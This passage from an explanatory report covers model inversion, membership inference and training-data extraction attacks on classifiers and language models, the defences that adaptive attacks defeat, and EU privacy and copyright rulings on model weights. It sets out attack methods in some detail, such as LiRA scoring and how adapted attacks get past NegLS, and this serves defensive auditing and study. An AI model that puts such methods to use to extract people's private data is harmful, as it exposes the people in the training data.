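The defences rank differently on CelebA. NegLS kept nearly all of its protection there, while the network trained with MID leaked more than the undefended one. RoLSS had the lowest attack accuracy, but its network recognised only 54 per cent of new photographs, so much of its apparent privacy may come from having learned less about the people. No defence in the table combines low leakage on both datasets with the accuracy of an undefended network.

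These scores come from the ordinary evaluator network, which counts many poor likenesses as matches. For NegLS on FaceScrub, however, the FaceNet distance between the reconstructions and real photographs also supports the result. It fell from 1.217 to 0.796 when the attack changed, slightly lower than the standard attack's distance on the undefended network.

The same changes helped much less with IF-GMI, the attack that also adjusts a generator's intermediate layers. They raised attack accuracy against NegLS from 0.087 to 0.532, but added at most six percentage points against any other defence. Unmodified IF-GMI already reached 0.935 against BiDO and 0.774 against MIDRE. A developer therefore cannot rely on a single attack, even an adapted one, to estimate leakage.

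Some designers had already tried to anticipate adaptive attackers. The NegLS team tested different losses and step sizes but, according to Smith and colleagues, did not test the combination that later succeeded. A designer who relies on experiments would have to try every combination, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Research on adversarial examples had the same problem. Some early defences made a classifier's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, so the standard search for harmful changes to an input failed and the classifier seemed robust. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that the harmful changes still existed and that attacks designed around the defence could find them. NegLS and Trap-MID seem to have failed on FaceScrub in a similar way, since the information about faces was still in the weights.

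Attack accuracy on FaceScrub rose for every network except the anti-adversarially trained one, which its designers built to test a theory, not as a practical defence. An attack's success rate is only a minimum estimate of what a model exposes. Differential privacy sets a maximum that also holds for future attacks, but only for the unit it protects, usually one record.

Newer defences need the same scrutiny, including LoFt, which Smith and colleagues did not test. LoFt restricts the number of independent directions in which a network's internal representation can vary. Zhou and colleagues report that it lowered attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 82.2 to 13.0 per cent, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 97.1 per cent. But the protection depends on how tight the restriction is, and attack accuracy was 77.8 per cent when the representation had 512 dimensions.

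### Returning less to the user

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also round the confidences it shows users, add noise to them or return only the winning label. None of these changes requires retraining, and none affects the classifier's accuracy as long as the winning label stays the same. But users lose information. A doctor, for example, would probably want to know whether a model was 51 or 99 per cent confident in a diagnosis.

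*Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against attackers who train a second network to turn confidences back into images. These attackers have to query the service to collect training examples, so the defence slightly alters the confidences it returns to make a network trained on them reconstruct private images badly. In the main version, the label with the highest confidence never changes.

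Attackers can adapt to altered outputs too. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a defence that "purifies" confidence scores by making them less sensitive to the input. It raised the reconstruction error on FaceScrub from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.4 per cent. A related defence adds noise designed to mislead the attacker's network, but an adaptive attacker reduced the error to 0.0271. Returning only labels removes the confidence scores, yet the label-only attack described earlier still recovered many faces that Gemini accepted.

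These measures cannot protect a model whose weights are public. Someone who has the weights can run the network without the service's final step, even if the published software includes it, and read all the confidences. Differential privacy and the defences in the table are different because they change the weights.

### Can people still inspect the model?

Limiting a model's outputs makes the model harder for outsiders to inspect. An auditor who receives only labels cannot compute gradients or run white-box activation maximisation, although the company that owns the model can still do both internally.

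For defences that change the weights, the evidence is mainly the gradients that Smith and colleagues plotted. As the previous section described, NegLS's gradients clearly traced facial features and Trap-MID's were sparse. TL-DMI's were faint but still recognisable. The alignment scores follow roughly the same order. On FaceScrub, NegLS scored 0.216, TL-DMI 0.034 and Trap-MID 0.011, compared with 0.144 for the undefended network. BiDO scored 0.200, so there is no sign that penalising dependence on the input made its gradients less face-like.

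None of this measures whether people understand the defended networks less well. Some effects seem likely from the way the defences work, but they are conjectures:

- With Trap-MID, activation maximisation may return the planted trigger instead of the features that the network uses on ordinary photographs. An auditor searching for backdoors could also mistake the trigger for an attack, since it works in the same way.
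- NegLS probably makes confidences less useful as a sign of when the network is unsure.
- TL-DMI could make part of an audit easier, because the frozen layers come from a public model that anyone can study separately.
- MIDRE may encourage a network to use several parts of a face, which could make its explanations more complete but also more diffuse.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything later computed from the model without going back to the training data, and it does not depend on obstructing the gradients. A developer can therefore publish visualisations of a differentially private model without weakening the guarantee, though the noise added in training might make them less clear. The guarantee would not cover explanations that show users the most influential training records, because those use the private data again.

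## What follows for releasing a model?

Nobody can take back published weights, so a developer has to allow for attacks that do not exist yet. What could leak depends on the model. A face classifier can reveal what someone looks like, and a model fine-tuned on a few hundred private records may reveal some of those records. A medical classifier with broad classes is more likely to reveal only that a known patient was in the training data. Regulators and courts disagree about whether weights contain personal data or copies of protected works. The main European test for personal data requires assurances that current experiments cannot provide.

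### Four releases compared

| Model | What an attacker needs | What could be recovered | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifier with one class per person | The weights, or many queries, and photographs of other people to train a generator | A likeness of a person in the training data | Strong that faces leak, disputed how often, weak for copies of particular photographs |
| Medical classifier with broad classes | A patient's scan, to test for membership; the weights and public scans, to reconstruct | Whether the patient was in the training data; a typical scan for each diagnosis | Good for membership, weak for reconstructing one patient's scan |
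| Model fine-tuned on a small private dataset | The weights before and after fine-tuning, or only prompts if the model generates text | Particular records | Good in small laboratory networks and some fine-tuned language models, little from real releases |
| Large language model | Prompts, often with the beginning of the text | Passages that the training data repeat often, and sometimes rare personal details | Strong for famous books, limited for private text that appears once |

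Replacing the names in a face classifier with numbers hides who a recovered face belongs to, but only from people who don't recognise it. Deleting the last layer should protect more, if the product can work without it. Many face recognisers can, because they compare the internal representations of two photographs and don't need an output for each person in the training data. Without those outputs, the usual attack has no output to maximise, though the remaining layers may still contain information about the training faces. Zhou and colleagues cover attacks that turn a representation back into an image, so the developer would have to protect stored representations separately.

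For the medical classifier, the typical scan is harmless if thousands of patients share the diagnosis, but it may not be if only four do. The developer should therefore check the smallest class, not the average one. Membership in the training data can be sensitive even for a large class, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease.

The danger of a membership attack depends heavily on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10 per cent of the patients in the training data and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If someone runs it on 100,000 records, of which 500 were in the training data, it flags about 50 patients correctly and 100 people wrongly, so only a third of the flags are right. If the attacker instead has one person in mind and already thinks there is an even chance that they were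 in the training data, a flag raises that chance to 99 per cent.

Fine-tuning on a small private dataset is probably the most dangerous of the four cases when the records themselves are secret, because it comes closest to the conditions for exact reconstruction. Publishing only an adapter does not help, because the adapter contains exactly what fine-tuning changed. The scans of backdoored language models also recovered whole fine-tuning examples, although those examples were unusually easy to find.

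A large language model has far too little capacity to store all its training data. This limits how much of the average document it can memorise, but doesn't guarantee that any particular document is safe. An address that appears on hundreds of copied web pages is more exposed than one that appears once.

### Why publication is permanent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, limit queries or withdraw the model when somebody finds a new attack. None of these measures affects copies that people have already downloaded.

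A reassuring inversion test can quickly go out of date. A developer who tested a deep face recogniser in 2018 with the 2015 attack would probably have measured an attack accuracy of zero. A year later, the generator-based attack in *The Secret Revealer* succeeded against the same kind of network.

Publishing a corrected model may create a new risk. NIST describes two kinds of machine unlearning, which aims to remove a person's data from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data, and approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights. In either case, anyone who kept the old weights still has a model trained on the data. After approximate unlearning, they can also compare the two versions, which may differ mainly because of the records the developer wanted to remove.

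Keeping the weights private is not a complete defence either. An attacker can query the model to build a working substitute, then run white-box attacks on the substitute. Building the substitute is called model extraction, which is different from extracting training data. But the owner of a private model can still respond to such attacks.

### Tests before release

The current edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a useful checklist. It divides privacy attacks on models that make predictions into data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction. Property inference recovers a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a sensitive characteristic. The report puts model inversion under data reconstruction, but says it produces class representatives and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. That is a fair summary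 of most results, but when each class is one person, a class representative can still reveal private information about that person.

Membership inference is the easiest of these attacks to measure, because the developer knows the right answers. One of the better methods, LiRA, trains a number of comparison models, some with a given record and some without it. It then computes

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

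Here s is a score based on the released model's logits for the record. N is the height at s of a bell curve whose average and variance come from comparison models trained with the record (in) or without it (out). If s is 6, the in and out averages are 5.5 and 3, and both standard deviations are 1, then the score is about 79 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

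For a large model, training even a few comparison models may cost too much. The developer can instead plant canaries, invented records that are unlike the real data and easy to identify. Suppose the developer makes 2,000 canaries, trains on a random half and runs an attack on all of them. If the attack flags 30 per cent of the canaries used in training and 1 per cent of the rest, then, ignoring sampling error, no differential privacy guarantee with δ = 0 and ε below ln(30/1), or about 3.4, can be correct for that model. NIST recommends such audits as a complement to theoretical guarantees, and cites methods that need only one training run. However, the developer has to plan the audit before training.

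The most informative test for a face classifier would be the comparison described earlier between training photographs and unseen photographs of the same people, together with line-ups judged by humans. For a language model, it would be an extraction test with a matched set of unseen texts. In every case, the developer should test the weights without the filters that will be used with them.

If an attack recovers none of 1,000 randomly chosen records, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 300 people in a dataset of 100,000. That figure applies only to the attack the developer ran. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, likewise says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance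 to those attacks only.

### Are the weights personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights meet that definition, publishing them requires a legal basis. People whose data was used in training could then ask to access, correct or erase it in the model as well as in the dataset.

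Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models may qualify as personal data under the GDPR because of model inversion and membership inference. Suppose a company has a model and a list of people in its training data. If the company can use the model to fill in facts missing from the list, the model works much like a pseudonymised dataset, which has no names but can be linked to individuals using additional information. The GDPR treats such datasets as personal data. The argument applies only to models where an attack works, and is stronger for some attacks than for others. In the warfarin attack, for example, a correct guess need not show that the model contains anything about the patient.

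The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the opposite position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It gave two main arguments that language models store no personal data.

The first argument concerns what the weights represent. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. The paper contrasts these fragments with vehicle identification numbers, IP addresses and other identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, because each of those points to a particular person or object. But the same reasoning would imply that a printed biography contains no personal data, since each letter in it has no personal content on its own. The test should be whether the fragments, as arranged, convey something about a person. A model that can write out nearly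 an entire novel from its opening words evidently contains more than general patterns of the language.

The second reason is that, under the Court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money or labour. The HmbBfDI considered that attacks on language models might be ruled out on both grounds, partly because checking whether an output is genuine requires access to the training data. Later experiments weaken this reason, because two commercial models continued a copyrighted novel when directly asked. People can also often check a fact about a neighbour without seeing any training data. However, the experiments used famous books, so they are weak evidence of how much effort it takes to obtain an ordinary person's details.

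The paper discusses model inversion only in a footnote, where it states that such attacks reveal statistical properties of the data, not whether the model stores that data. This is reasonable for a language model, which has no class for each person, but not for a face classifier, which the paper does not claim to cover.

### The EDPB's test

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the EDPB rejected any general rule. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. "Extraction" here includes deducing data from the weights, so it covers what earlier sections called reconstruction. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably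 likely to use.

Models whose purpose is to provide personal data fail automatically, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, the national authority has to assess each case, considering the training data, the cost of an attack, the available technology and what else an attacker might know. A public model may need to resist more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB suggests testing for attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction.

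The EDPB and the Hamburg authority also disagree about what happens after unlawful training. Hamburg considers that a company using someone else's language model isn't responsible for how the developer obtained the data. The EDPB says that if the model still contains personal data, the company should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful, which gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity.

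The available evidence cannot fully support such a claim. The test protects every person in the data, but most experiments report an average over a sample, which may miss the unusual people who are likely to be most at risk. Experiments also cover only the attacks that somebody ran, not all the reasonably likely means that the test covers. Differential privacy limits future attacks, but usually for one record rather than for everything about one person. The EDPB also puts no number on "insignificant", so nobody can say which ε would be small enough.

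The EDPB counts information that someone infers about an individual from a model as personal data even if it is inaccurate, whereas researchers count a reconstructed face as a failure if it shows the wrong person. If an attacker publishes that face under the target's name, the target may still suffer, but none of the usual measures of inversion would record a leak.

The EDPB says developers should keep, among other documents, an analysis of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. This ratio helps show whether a model could store its whole dataset, but not whether it stores a particular record.

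### Regulators and lawmakers since 2025

Not all German authorities have followed Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's regulator accepts that a person may be identifiable from numerically coded data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* (2024). The federal commissioner (BfDI) wrote in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) that AI models generally cannot be reliably and completely anonymised, given the volume of training data.

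The BfDI also uses "memorisation" more broadly than most researchers do, to include outputs that reproduce the meaning of training data in other words. This matters when many web pages mention the same person. Removing any one page would hardly change the model's output about them, so no single page has a high memorisation score, yet the output may still reveal a lot about them. Tests that look for exact wording would also miss paraphrased information.

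The BfDI evaluated responses from thirty organisations and individuals, which *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises for the regulator. One sixth of respondents thought language models were always anonymous, one sixth thought they never were, and the rest wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. More than half of the responses came from business, so they do not represent public or expert opinion in general.

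Of the answers on erasure requests, 76 per cent favoured measures in the system around the model, such as output filters, and only 4 per cent considered machine unlearning usable. Filters may be the only practical option for now, as the summary suggests, but they leave the memorised data in the model, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot make anyone use filters. Publishing the weights therefore also limits how well the developer can respond to people who later exercise their rights.

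In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case was about coded comments from shareholders and creditors. By the same reasoning, a file of model weights could be personal data for a laboratory that can extract records from it but not for a small business that only runs the model.

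The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a test of this kind into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. A developer might then have argued that a model's weights were not personal data in its own hands, even though people who downloaded the weights could attack them.

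In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the proposed change. They said it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go beyond the Court's case law, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026). A compromise text circulated among the member states later that month removed the new definition, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported. The 21 May version also left it out, and in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the GDPR reforms as still before the Council, which represents the member states. The existing definition and the EDPB's opinion still applied then.

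### Do weights contain copies of works?

Copyright law raises a similar question, and two courts gave different answers in November 2025.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which OpenAI's models had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that fixing the lyrics in the parameters was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though they existed there only as probability values. It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception covers copies made to analyse works, not works that remain in the model. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

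A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy in principle. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and found that these weights did not store Getty's works and never had. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

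The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, and had different evidence. The Munich court had model outputs containing the lyrics. Getty's remaining claim in London did not depend on showing that the weights stored its photographs, so that ruling is a poor guide to cases where someone has extracted a particular image, as researchers did with some of Stable Diffusion's training images in 2023.

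Neither judgment settles how easily someone must be able to extract a work before the weights count as containing it. In the earlier experiment with *The Da Vinci Code*, a language model had memorised most of the book by one measure, but only about an eighth of it was realistically extractable word for word. The Munich court did not have to choose between such measures, because simple prompts produced the lyrics. A court would have to choose if a model assigned a passage a probability far above chance but nobody could realistically get the model to produce it.
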